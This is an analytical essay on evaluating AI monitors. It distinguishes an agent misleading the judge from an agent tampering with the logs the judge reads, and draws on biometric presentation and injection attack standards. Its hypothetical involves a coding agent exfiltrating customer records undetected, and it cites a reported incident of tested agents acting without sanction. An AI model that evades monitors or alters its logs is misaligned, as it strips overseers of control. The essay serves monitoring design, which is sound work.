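# Deceiving an AI monitor and tampering with its inputs: should evaluations model the two separately?

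## What a monitor does, and the two ways it can be defeated

AI monitoring means watching what an AI model does while it works, so that a person or a program can step in when the model does something forbidden. It matters most for agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps, for example by running commands, editing files and sending messages. A monitor is the whole system that records what the model does, passes the record on and decides whether anything is wrong, not just the program that raises the alarm. The part that decides, called the judge, can be another AI model, a fixed rule or a person.

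Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in its billing software and forbids it to copy customer records off the machine. Partway through the job, the agent copies the records to an outside server.

In version A, the log shows the full copying command, with its time and destination. The judge reads the log, mistakes the command for a routine backup and raises no alarm. In version B, the command is missing from the log the judge reads, because the line was lost or replaced with a harmless one somewhere between the agent's act and the judge. The judge again raises no alarm, which is the correct decision given the log it received.

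The two versions look alike to the company because in both the records are gone and no alarm was raised. A test that counts only missed alarms would also treat them the same, but they need very different repairs. The company needs a better judge in version A. In version B, even an excellent judge could miss the theft, because the company lacks a log that the agent cannot alter. Should evaluations of AI monitoring therefore model the two as separate classes of attack, each with its own tests and results, or is one class with a single rate of missed alarms enough?

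Version A is a judgment attack, in which the record is accurate but the attacker leads the judge to the wrong conclusion. Version B is a pipeline attack, in which the attacker alters, replaces or deletes the record before it reaches the judge. In both, the attacker of interest is an untrusted model, meaning one that its developers watch because they cannot rule out that it would act against them. Both failures can also happen without an attacker, for example when a tired reviewer approves something without checking it carefully or when log lines are lost because a disk is full.

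Biometric systems, which recognize people by their faces, fingerprints or voices, have faced a similar pair of problems for a quarter of a century. An attacker can hold a mask up to a working camera, or leave the camera alone and replace the image after it is captured. The field now has separate standards for the two, which makes it a useful precedent. How far that precedent applies to AI monitors depends on how each system works.

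### From the model's behaviour to the alarm

A monitor starts with the model's behaviour, which is everything the model produces or does. For the billing agent, this includes the copying command, any reasoning it wrote beforehand, and the closing note reporting that the test now passes. The agent wrote that note and can leave out anything, so the note is not a reliable record of what happened, though readers easily mistake it for one.

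The record starts at the recording point, the first component outside the model's control that writes down what the model produced or did. For a coding agent, this could be the program that receives each command and saves a copy before running it. Every later stage works from that copy, so if an act never passes through the recording point, no later stage can recover it. Such gaps are among the cases that are hard to classify as either deception or tampering.

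A real incident shows the value of evidence that does not depend on the agent's own account. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, describes a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems, investigated, and found that some of the agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

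The record is then stored in a file or database for seconds or months, and its security depends on who can write to or delete from that place. Storage may get less attention than judging does. In a personal note on AISI's work, Taylor, a researcher close to the subject, lists logging, incident response and reproducibility among the neglected areas of oversight, though this is an informed opinion and not based on a count of papers. The accompanying recommendations to developers include keeping logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour.

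The stored log is usually filtered or summarised before it reaches the judge, because an agent that works for hours can leave thousands of lines, and a judge that reads all of them is slow and expensive. A filter drops lines that match a list of harmless commands, or a summary condenses an hour of work into a page. This stage can turn version A into version B by removing the copying command from what the judge reads, while the company's stored log remains intact.

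The input pipeline is everything between the model's behaviour and the judge: recording, storage, filtering, summarising and the transmission between them. In simple monitors, the judge checks what arrives for a forbidden word or command. In more ambitious ones, the judge is a language model that gives a whole stretch of work a suspicion score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. According to Taylor's note, developers increasingly use AI systems to read the reasoning of other AI systems.

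In the last step, the monitor responds by blocking the action, undoing it, stopping the agent or calling a person. An attacker could also suppress the alarm without interfering with the record or the judge. Under the definitions above, this is neither a judgment attack nor a pipeline attack. Biometrics has an equivalent attack, which its two standards also leave out.

Monitoring of this kind is a central tool of AI control, which covers safety measures meant to work even if the model is acting against its developers. These measures operate while the model is in use and can block or roll back suspicious outputs. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* contrasts them with evidence, gathered before use, that the model is aligned, meaning it has the aims its developers intended.

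What can a recording point write down? AISI published that post in May 2026 to introduce a longer report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on 25 expert interviews and a review of the literature. The post names four surfaces that oversight reads:

- internal activations, the traces of the model's computations as it runs
- chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out while it works on a task
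- external actions, such as the billing agent's commands
- communication between agents, where several AI systems work together

(The report's abstract instead divides the field into five sources of oversight signal, including memory architectures and honesty training.) The surfaces give a judge different information. Taylor's summary ranks written reasoning as the most informative signal at present, though it is under significant pressure. Monitoring actions alone provides a baseline for tasks in which a harmful act is plainly incriminating. Copying customer records to an unfamiliar server might qualify, if the judge can tell which servers are unfamiliar.

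Taylor and colleagues' main finding is that current oversight rests on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers intervene. They identify more than twenty ways this could happen, and most of the prominent ones concern what the surfaces reveal. For example, models may stop reasoning in readable text, or may recognise a test and behave well for its duration. Each surface also needs its own recording point and its own route to the judge, which matters more for the choice between one attack class and two. A company that secures its log of commands may still leave its copy of the agent's reasoning unsecured.

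### From the face to the decision

A biometric check follows a similar chain of steps. *Measuring Strength of Authentication* (2015), a discussion draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides it into data capture, signal processing, comparison and decision, with a separate data store.

Suppose a woman unlocks her bank account with her face. At capture, a camera takes an image, called a sample, of the face in front of it. Signal processing then extracts a compact set of measurements from the sample, called the probe. The comparator scores how similar the probe is to the reference, the measurements the bank stored when she enrolled. At the decision stage, the system lets her in if the score meets a threshold and turns her away if it doesn't.

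The check uses a score because no two captures of a face are identical. Unlike a password, a face can only match closely enough, and any threshold on closeness will lead to some false matches and some false rejections. The standards have separate error rates for these mistakes. NIST also stresses that a face is no secret, since people post theirs on social media and employers put them on company websites. An attacker can probably find the woman's face in a minute. The check therefore has to rely on two other assumptions. The first is that the woman herself is in front of the camera, which a false presentation makes untrue. The second is that the image being compared is the one the camera took, which an injected sample makes untrue.

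### Seven, eight, nine or eleven places to attack

The practice of listing the weak points of this chain goes back to three IBM researchers, Ratha, Connell and Bolle. *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics* (2001) describes the "security holes" of such systems and proposes remedies for some of them. *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength* (2001) returns to the subject and also quantifies the strength of one fingerprint-matching method. Both papers warn that resistance to attack matters especially in unattended remote uses such as e-commerce.

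Later authors redrew the list many times, with different numbers of points. *Security in biometric systems* (Serratosa, 2020) has eight. The first four are the false biometric at the sensor, the extraction process, the comparison module and the database, and the other four are treated together as the injection of false packets and the replaying of old ones. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) has seven. *Biometrics 101*, an IBM report by Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2002), has eleven because it adds the enrolment centre and the application that the biometric check protects. NIST's diagram also has eleven, but they are not all the same as IBM's. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1 has nine.

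Most of the differences are in whether a component and the channel leading out of it are split or merged. The disagreement about the sensor is more substantive. Bolle and colleagues listed a fake biometric presented at the sensor as threat 1, and included under it replay attacks carried out by tampering with the sensor. Threat 2 was an attack on the channel behind the sensor. NIST separated these cases: a presentation attack is its point 1, overriding the capture device is point 2, and extracting or modifying the sample is point 3. Recent work on injection attacks counts a falsified camera as injection, along with interference on the channel. Tampering with the sensor, once grouped with presentation attacks, is therefore now grouped with attacks on the channel. The distinction is now whether the attacker showed something false to a sensor that was working properly. This also suits AI monitoring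 better, since a corrupted recording point would be grouped with corrupted records rather than with deceived monitors.

Bolle and colleagues thought the main danger was at the front of the chain. They called the presentation of fake or previously acquired biometrics, "either physically or electronically", the greatest threat, and asked designers to examine threats 1 and 2 in particular. In 2002 they wrote that electronic impersonation was becoming feasible, or would soon become so.

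The nine points of ISO/IEC 30107-1 are easiest to see in a diagram from a talk by Carta (2025), *Injection attack*. Carta edited the European specification on injection attacks and directs a laboratory that tests products against such attacks, so he knows the material well and also has an interest in its importance. The diagram marks point 1 as the presentation attack and point 2 as the biometric data injection attack. At the other seven points an attacker can:

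- override the signal processor
- modify the probe on its way to the comparator
- override the comparator
- modify the score
- override the decision
- override or modify the database
- modify the stored reference on its way to the comparator

Point 1 was the first to get a standard. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly published the first edition of 30107-1 in 2016 and the second in 2023. Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, gives the standard's definition of a presentation attack, which covers anything that someone presents at the point of capture in order to disrupt how the system works. The thing presented can be a mask, a photograph, a screen or an altered body part. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) acknowledges that both insiders and outsiders can subvert a security system at any point, but it limits the whole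 series to attacks at the capture device.

Point 2 had no standard until November 2024, when the European standards body CEN published its technical specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. It covers only type 2 attacks and leaves the testing of presentation attacks to ISO/IEC 30107. An international version is being drafted. The first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), defines an injection attack as replacing the sample from the capture device with another one before the system extracts features. One of its examples is a deepfake video that an attacker feeds in through a virtual camera, which is software that the computer treats as a real camera. This definition covers only one point in the system, between the sensor and feature extraction, whereas Serratosa's "injection" covered four.

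Neither standard covers the seven remaining points. The usual reasoning is that ordinary computer security can protect them. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* classifies any attack behind the sensor as indirect, meaning that the attacker needs access to the system's inner modules and, in most cases, knowledge of how they work. It argues that better channels, equipment and perimeter security can prevent such attacks, whereas presentation attacks exploit a purely biometric weakness that needs its own remedies. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) takes a similar position. Its threat model includes attacks on the processor and on the final result, but the study concentrates on presentation and digital injection on the grounds that models, applications and servers are typically better protected.

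I find that reasoning good for a bank's server room and weaker for the database.

Busch, who convenes the ISO/IEC working group behind the presentation standard, names the capture device, the transmission of data and the data store as the three main targets in a biometric system. The two standards cover the first and part of the second. An attacker who can insert a new reference into the data store needs neither a mask nor a deepfake, and a product could pass the tests of both standards while still being vulnerable to this attack.

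### When the camera belongs to the person being checked

The 2021 scheme classifies injection as an indirect attack, the kind that good perimeter security is supposed to prevent. Three years later, injection had its own specification, mainly because camera ownership had changed.

At an airport gate, the operator of the identity check owns the camera, the computer and the cable between them. To swap an image on that cable, an attacker has to break into equipment that someone else guards. In a remote identity check, such as one for opening a bank account from home, the camera is part of the customer's own phone or laptop. If the customer is the attacker, they can tamper with the image before it reaches any equipment the operator protects. NIST noted in 2015 that an unsupervised user can modify or override the capture device itself.

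ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), the proposal that led to the working draft, argues that remote identity checks through mobile apps and web browsers may open new ways of attacking recognition, including injection. The 2025 draft adds that the attacker needs partial control over the device, which means that the device is unsupervised most of the time. The attack is easier on an ordinary computer, where many programs can imitate a camera. It takes more skill on a phone but is still possible. The draft also states that an application cannot be sure that its data comes from the trusted capture device.

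A lack of supervision also helps the person with the mask, and the 2023 presentation standard says that this lack has held back the use of biometrics over untrusted networks. According to Carta, attackers turn to injection partly because defences against presentation attacks work well. Good systems now easily detect a screen held up to the camera. A video fed straight into the data stream shows no screen to detect and loses little or no quality.

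Demand for remote checks grew at the same time, and Carta credits European rules on money laundering and digital identity with speeding up that growth. He also quotes two growth figures for injection attacks: 200% in 2023, from the analyst firm Gartner, and 783% in 2024, from iProov, which sells face verification. These figures support the claim that the attacks are spreading, but without starting numbers they give little indication of how common the attacks are.

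### A first alignment of the two systems

The closest AI counterpart to the attacker's own camera is a log that the agent can reach. A coding agent often has broad permissions on the machine where it works. If the company records or stores the log on that machine, it is in roughly the bank's position. If it does both elsewhere, its position is closer to the airport's.

The correspondence below is only approximate, for two reasons. First, a mask is a false object, whereas the billing agent's command in version A was a real act that the judge misread. Second, an injection attack occurs before feature extraction, but a pipeline attack can occur at any point up to the judge, including some of the seven points that the biometric standards leave out.

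| Biometric check | AI monitor |
|---|---|
| The person in front of the camera | The untrusted model's behaviour |
| Capture by the camera | The recording point |
| The sample on its way to processing | The record in storage and transmission |
| Signal processing, which extracts features | Filtering or summarising |
| Comparison and decision | The judge |
| Access granted or refused | The response: no action, an alarm or a block |
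| Presentation attack: something false in front of a working sensor | Judgment attack: a faithful record that the judge misreads |
| Injection attack: another sample replaces the captured one before feature extraction | Pipeline attack: an altered, replaced or incomplete record reaches the judge |

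## How biometrics tests defences against false presentations

Presentation attack detection (PAD) is the part of a biometric system that is meant to distinguish a real face from a mask, a photograph or a screen. It can accept a mask as a real face, which may let an impostor into someone's bank account, or reject a real face as a mask, in which case the bank turns away its own customer. The second error is fairly easy to measure, since a laboratory can recruit a few hundred people and count how many the system rejects. The first is much harder to measure, because a laboratory can't assemble a representative sample of the masks that impostors might use.

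Laboratories take their method from ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), which is part of the same series as the document containing the nine attack points (Part 1). It defines the error rates and the kinds of test, but the bodies that certify products set the pass marks.

### Counting errors species by species

Testers count errors separately for each attack species, a class of attack instruments made the same way but copying different people. Fake fingerprints cast in the same way from the same material form one species, even though each has its own ridge pattern. Testers often call the production method a "recipe", and changing it can greatly change how often the attack succeeds.

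The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with one species that the detector classifies as genuine. Suppose a laboratory presents species s to the detector n times. Let R be 1 for each attempt that the detector recognises as an attack and 0 for each one that it misses. Then:

APCER(s) = 1 − (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks. With m genuine presentations, and F equal to 1 for each one that the detector wrongly flags and 0 otherwise:

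BPCER = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₘ) / m

A detector that catches 93 of 100 masks and flags 4 of 200 customers has an APCER of 7% for that species of mask and a BPCER of 2%.

Neither figure means much without the other, since a detector that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a presentation counts as an attack. A lower threshold catches more masks but rejects more customers. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)*, a NIST test of face software, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) therefore held one rate at 1% and reported the other. Holding BPCER at 1% suits a border gate, where nearly all travellers are honest and a false alarm holds up the queue. Holding APCER at 1% suits access to bank accounts, where a missed attack is expensive. Busch recommends fixing APCER and reporting BPCER. BPCER20, for example, is the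 BPCER when the APCER is 5%, or one attack in 20. He advises against the equal error rate, which describes the threshold at which the two rates are equal, a threshold few operators would have reason to choose.

Testers also have to decide how to score cases where the detector returns no result. ISO/IEC 30107-3 has separate non-response rates for these cases. Ngan and colleagues instead counted every failure to process an image as a detected attack, so crashing on masks improves the software's APCER, while crashing on customers worsens its BPCER. This rule is sensible if the real system also refuses entry after a crash.

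### The detector alone and the whole system

A mask that gets past the detector still has to resemble the customer. ISO/IEC therefore distinguish tests of the detector from tests of the full system, which includes the comparison with the stored reference. An intermediate level tests the capture device together with its detector. The main figure in a full-system test is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impostor attacks using one species (type of attack instrument) that the system accepts.

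Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts with masks of enrolled customers. The detector passes 40 of them as real faces. The comparator accepts 25 of those 40 and rejects the other 15 as not similar enough to the customer. The APCER is 40% and the IAPAR is 25%.

A bank deciding whether to buy the system should care most about the 25%. The 40% is still useful to know, because a strict comparator can cover for a weak detector only until attackers make better likenesses. A strict comparator also rejects more genuine customers, and IAPAR does not register that cost. The 2023 edition added a measure that does, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR):

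RIAPAR = IAPAR + false reject rate, both at the same comparison threshold

If the system in the example rejects 3% of genuine customers, its RIAPAR is 28%. A system that rejects everyone has an IAPAR of zero and a RIAPAR of 100%.

### Why the worst species counts

Suppose a laboratory tests two products with three species, making 100 attempts with each. The table gives the share of attacks that each product misses.

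| | Paper photo | Silicone mask | Tablet screen | Average | Worst species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 0% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Product B | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Attackers do not pick a species at random, so product A's slightly better average is misleading. Once someone discovers that tablets work on product A, everyone who hears of it will bring a tablet, and the relevant miss rate becomes 30%. The average also depends on the laboratory's arbitrary choice of how many attempts to make with each species. If it had made 1,000 attempts with paper photos instead of 100, product A's pooled miss rate would have fallen to 2.5% without any change in the product.

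ISO/IEC 30107-3 gives a similar example with ten species, one of which always succeeds against the first of two systems. In that example, the first system becomes the better one if the operator can keep attackers from using that species. An airport guard would notice a traveller holding up a tablet, but nobody supervises a remote check, so product A's weakness with tablets is decisive for a bank.

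The standard also uses attack potential, a measure of an attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation, to limit which species are compared. A custom silicone mask of the kind Busch shows in his slides cost more than $3,000 in 2018, whereas a paper photo costs almost nothing. The headline figure is the APCER of the most successful species at a given attack potential, so the same product can have a low figure against casual attackers and a high one against well-funded ones.

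Reporting the maximum tends to overstate the worst miss rate, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. If a detector truly misses 3% of attacks with each of ten species, and the laboratory makes 100 attempts with each, the worst observed rate will be 6% or more in about 57% of such tests. This errs on the side of caution, but a small difference between two products' worst species may be due to chance.

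### What zero successes prove

Many certificates rest on tests in which the laboratory attacked the product many times and never got in. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018), a survey of the field, partly explains the appeal of a zero result. Under the 2017 edition of the standard, testers could treat an attack instrument as successful if it worked once. Similarly, according to the 2023 edition, any rate above zero proves only that the instrument can work, since a more practised tester might get a higher rate.

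Zero successes do not prove that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The limit is 1.98% for 150 attempts and 0.99% for 300. A product with no misses in 150 attempts could therefore still let in one attacker in 51. A product with a true rate of 1% would get through 150 attempts with no misses 22% of the time. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a laboratory would need about 3,000 attempts with each species.

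Pooling results across species doesn't help much. Testing six species 150 times each without a successful attack gives an upper limit of 0.33% on the success rate over all 900 attempts, but only for an attacker who uses the six in equal proportions. For an attacker who uses only one species, the limit is still about 2%. If the system allows retries and each is independent, a 2% chance of success per attempt grows to about 50% after 35 attempts, so capping retries can reduce the risk as much as a better detector.

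The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the attempts are independent. A laboratory may well make its 150 attempts with ten masks, using each one 15 times. If the quality of the mask determines the outcome, the laboratory has in effect run only ten trials, and the limit rises to 26%. ISO/IEC 30107-3 therefore links the uncertainty for a species to the number of artefacts and the number of individuals in the test. A certificate that gives only the number of attempts omits the information a reader most needs to judge that uncertainty.

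### Laboratory levels and certificates

Certification schemes turn these measures into a pass or a fail. The best known commercial scheme, run by the US test laboratory iBeta, has three levels of increasingly demanding attacks. According to Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta*, iBeta sets the APCER limit at 0% and often sets the BPCER limit at 15%. The public listing confirms only that a product passed, so a listed product may reject one genuine customer in seven. Buyers have to ask the vendor for the real figure, which many vendors do not publish. Paravision sells face recognition and did well in a public test that competes with such certificates, but its complaint is fair, because a 15% limit lets a vendor reach a 0% APCER by making the detector very strict.

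The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, certifies biometric components such as the fingerprint reader in a phone. Accredited laboratories test the whole component, so the programme sets a limit on IAPAR for each species. FIDO's certificate is hard to compare with iBeta's because iBeta's limit on APCER requires the detector to catch every attack, while FIDO's limit allows some attacks to succeed against the complete component.

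Government rules are another reason to test. The 2025 version of NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, calls for PAD in remote face checks and refers to ISO/IEC 30107-3 for the test method. Many public bodies and their suppliers follow these guidelines, so a laboratory report has become nearly a requirement for vendors in that market.

Some products instead go through Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. Its evaluators rate how much effort and expertise a successful attack took. ISO/IEC recommend the same approach for PAD, in which evaluators assume that the attacker always uses the best artefact available, measure the detection rate against it, and then rate how hard the artefact was to make.

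### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

Certificates show that a product passed, while public tests also show how much products differ in performance. NIST accepted face PAD software from any developer in January and February 2023 and received 82 algorithms from 45 developers. It ran them on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones, which it kept on its own computers. All the software was passive, meaning it judged a finished picture without asking the user to blink or turn. The test did not cover injection attacks.

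NIST tested the software against nine types of attack without telling developers in advance which ones it would use. All nine were publicly documented, so a developer could have prepared for any of them. One task was to detect people posing as someone else, and the other was to detect people trying to avoid recognition, as a banned gambler might at a casino.

The best software did very well on familiar attacks. Four algorithms missed none of the 1,417 printed or displayed photos while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine images, and one missed none of the 207 images of flexible silicone masks. Ngan and colleagues report an uncertainty of ±0 for these results, which is too optimistic. They estimated it by resampling the observed scores, and resampling a set with no misses can never produce one. By the calculation above, zero misses in 207 images is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 1.4%.

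Nearly all the algorithms did poorly on other types. On type 4, which NIST has not otherwise named, the best algorithm in the impersonation task missed 13% of attacks and the tenth best missed 59%. In the evasion task, the best algorithm missed 62% of attacks of the same type.

The spread within a single product is even more instructive. Here are the evasion results of one algorithm from the Korean developer Kakao Brain, again with 1% of genuine images wrongly flagged:

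| Attack type | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|
| Type 5 (not named) | 0% |
| Protective face mask | 1.4% |
| Type 7 (not named) | 14% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 57% |
| Type 4 (not named) | 82% |

On type 5, the best rival missed 34%, far more than Kakao Brain did. Both rows are correct measurements of the same software, but a buyer who saw only the type 5 row would think Kakao Brain had solved the problem, and one who saw only the last row would think the product useless.

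In NIST's original pictures of the photo and tablet attacks, the frame of the picture and the attacker's hands were usually visible. NIST also ran the test with the pictures zoomed in until both were out of view. Error rates rose for every algorithm, in some cases a great deal. One of the four algorithms with a perfect score on the original pictures dropped out of the top ten. The software had probably learned partly to recognise hands and frames, which an attacker can easily keep out of the picture.

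Ngan and colleagues improved detection simply by adding up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack and on most types of evasion, which suggests that the algorithms missed different attacks.

### The Homeland Security tests

Software that judges stored pictures is only part of a remote identity check. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also tested systems with live users and their phones. Its first round, in 2024, covered six active systems, which ask the user to do something, and 15 passive ones. About 660 volunteers took part, and testers made more than 1,200 attacks. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, DHS set a benchmark of under 3% for both APCER and BPCER, and sorted the attacks into classes A, B and C, in order of sophistication.

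Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, but one system missed 88% of the attacks made with screens and printouts, which are among the easiest to prepare. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports a median miss rate of 2% for those attacks. Each active system ran on two kinds of phone, which made 12 combinations. Ten of them met the benchmark for class A attacks, but only six did for the harder attacks in classes B and C.

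This security made the active systems frustrating for genuine users. Their BPCER ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, and none met the benchmark. A bank that rejected its customers more than half the time would probably lose them. Users aged 46 and over ran into errors about 20% of the time, compared with 9% for younger adults.

The second round, whose results came out in March 2026, assessed six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met the threshold for BPCER, but only Paravision's met the threshold for APCER, at 1.7%. Among the active systems, only Idemia's met every threshold, with an APCER of 3.3%, a BPCER of 4.8% and an average transaction time of 23 seconds. Another active system let no attacks through but narrowly missed the BPCER threshold of 5%. The two rounds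 did not use the same systems or thresholds, so the results don't show that passive products have got worse since 2024.

The figures are severe partly because of how DHS computed them. Incode, a vendor whose passive system had the second-lowest APCER, explains that the published number is the error rate for the worst attack subtype within the worst class. A system with no errors on three subtypes and 13% on a fourth is therefore reported as 13%. Incode wants buyers to look at all the subtypes, which is reasonable when choosing between products, but an attacker needs only the fourth subtype to exploit the system.

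Lighting also affects how often these systems reject genuine users. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems for DHS on 634 volunteers, without any attacks. The vendors had tuned their products to reject 1% of genuine users. In office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine rejected fewer than 3% of users on all three phone models. Four did so when an app took the picture automatically, and only one did in near darkness. One product made no errors in office light, but in the dark it rejected 66% of users on an iPhone and 4% on a Samsung phone.

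These errors mainly inconvenience genuine users, but they also affect security indirectly. Howard and colleagues point out that genuine users vastly outnumber attackers, so operators with angry customers will be tempted to loosen the threshold. If they do, the detector will miss more attacks in good light as well, and its certified APCER will no longer apply to the system in use.

### The species nobody tried

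The main criticism of PAD certificates is that they cover only the species the laboratory tried. ISO/IEC make the same point in their standard. Age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixing ratio can all change how a fake fingerprint performs, so it is easy to define tens of thousands of species from existing materials. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results would still not carry over to a new material. The standard adds that laboratories may not reproduce each other's error rates, because the results depend heavily on the tester's skill.

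The confidence calculation also depends on the species tested. The 2% limit after 150 clean attempts applies only to further attempts with the same species, made equally well. More attempts with that species would not give a limit for any other.

The field has several answers, all only partly satisfying. The oldest is to rank attacks in levels by the effort they take. Resisting expensive, skilfully made masks is at least stronger evidence for a product than resisting paper photos. But a detector isn't necessarily weakest against the attacks that take the most effort. NIST's zoomed photos took no more skill or money than the originals, yet they were harder to detect.

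The iris survey describes an "unseen attack" design, in which developers train a detector without one type of attack and then test it on that type. This directly estimates how much performance drops on a new type of attack. NIST kept its attack types secret for a similar purpose, but this was a weaker version because developers could have guessed the types from the public literature. Even a strict version measures the drop only for attacks that the tester already knows about.

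The third answer is to test again, with new species and after every substantial update. ISO/IEC warn that even slight changes in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, so a certificate can become outdated even if attacks don't change. Incode's results show why retesting is useful but hard to interpret. Its passive system came second to Paravision's in the second DHS round, and Paravision says the runner-up's APCER was eight times its own, which would be about 14%. Two to three months after finalising the models for that test, Incode passed iBeta's Level 3, which uses hyper-realistic masks, with an APCER of 0%. Incode attributes the result to rapid retraining. The product may well have improved, but the two tests also used different attacks. Because iBeta's test did not include the DHS subtypes, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop in APCER came from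 retraining.

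## How biometrics tests defences against injected data

Laboratories test presentation attack detection (PAD) by presenting masks, photographs and tablets to a working camera, so the results apply only to attacks shown to the camera. A product can therefore stop every mask in the test and still accept an injected video, which an attacker feeds into the system without showing it to the camera.

Injection also removes some of the clues that PAD software relies on. In NIST's test, detection got worse once the picture frame and the attacker's hands were out of view, and an injected video shows neither. The attacker may not even need a fake. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of the international standard, lists unaltered recordings among the things an attacker can inject, such as a video of the customer from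 an earlier session. Such a video shows the real, living customer, so it contains no signs of a mask or deepfake for a detector to find.

In a 2023 conference paper, Carta and colleagues injected video into state-of-the-art face PAD systems and concluded that the attack can challenge even these. The ISO/IEC draft cites the paper among its examples of injection attacks, along with an earlier one in which Carta's group attacked a remote identity check that combined a passport with face recognition. One working attack is enough to prove that injection is feasible, but it doesn't show how often injection succeeds against products on sale. The NIST test did not address that either.

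Injection is also easier to repeat. An attacker who has found a way to feed in false data can do it many times, without having to put a mask in front of a camera for each attempt. Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026) reports a talk by Chris Allgrove of Ingenium, a laboratory that sells such tests. Allgrove thinks injection is probably slightly harder to start than a presentation attack but is getting easier, partly because online communities, one of which has 45,000 users, share instructions.

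### One specification and one draft

Work on the European specification, CEN/TS 18099, began in September 2021 and took three years. Carta, its editor, argues that without a shared method each laboratory can develop its own test plan. Two certificates could then be based on quite different tests. CEN approved the specification provisionally, for an initial three years, and planned to ask its members after two years, in late 2026, whether to make it a full European standard.

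The test in CEN/TS 18099 has not changed since 2024, although some national editions carry later dates. The Slovenian edition, dated 2025, is identical to the 2024 text. The Swedish edition, approved in February 2026, is a first edition with the same scope and length (37 pages). An Irish standards shop still listed the 2024 document as the latest in May 2026.

A joint group of cybersecurity and biometrics experts began work on the international version, ISO/IEC 25456, in January 2025, again with Carta as editor. CEN sells its specification, but the first ISO/IEC working draft, from April 2025, is public and follows CEN's structure almost heading by heading. The figures below come from that draft, which still contains editor's notes on unsettled points, and they may change in the final standard.

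### The way in and the false face

Suppose an attacker wants to open a bank account in someone else's name. They need a route by which false data can enter the system, called the injection method, and they need the false data itself, called the injection instrument. The two depend on different features of the target:

| | Injection method | Injection instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Software that poses as a camera; replacing images on their way from the real camera | An old recording, a deepfake, a fully generated face |
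| What determines the choice | The platform, such as a browser or a phone app | What the check asks for, such as a selfie, a video or a live conversation |
| Defences | Detecting virtual cameras and altered devices, authenticating the device, protecting the channel | Unpredictable challenges, searching the sample for artefacts |

ISO/IEC uses the term "attack type" for each pairing of a method with an instrument species. All the face deepfakes from one program, for example, form one species. Two methods and ten species therefore yield up to 20 attack types.

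An attack fails if the bank blocks either its method or its instrument. ISO/IEC recommend defending against both, so that an attacker has to get past two defences, but a developer may choose to build only one. Distinguishing method from instrument also helps developers decide what to fix. If a laboratory gets several kinds of deepfake past the system using one virtual camera, the developer can stop them all by detecting that camera, at least until an attacker finds another route. Better deepfake detection would also work against routes nobody has thought of yet.

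Challenges are one defence against instruments. The system might ask the customer to turn their head right and then left, or left and then right. If it picks between these two sequences at random, a video prepared in advance will match half the time. With 100 equally likely sequences, the video will match 1% of the time, which is good protection as long as the bank also limits retries.

An attacker can respond by performing the challenge themselves while software replaces their face with the customer's in real time. ISO/IEC expect live fakes to contain more visible defects than prepared ones, because the attacker has no time to clean them up. Random challenges therefore push attackers towards fakes that are easier to detect, although this advantage will shrink as live deepfakes improve.

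Defences against injection methods have a more basic weakness, because an application cannot reliably confirm that the images it receives came from its camera. Developers therefore usually turn to cryptography. The draft requires cryptographic protection along the whole channel from the capture device to the biometric system, but excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms from its scope. A digital signature proves only that nobody changed the image after signing, so an attacker who owns the phone can swap the image beforehand and have the phone sign the false one.

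Signing data inside the camera would close much of this gap, but many consumer cameras remain unprotected. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider such signing technically possible but don't expect it to become mandatory soon.

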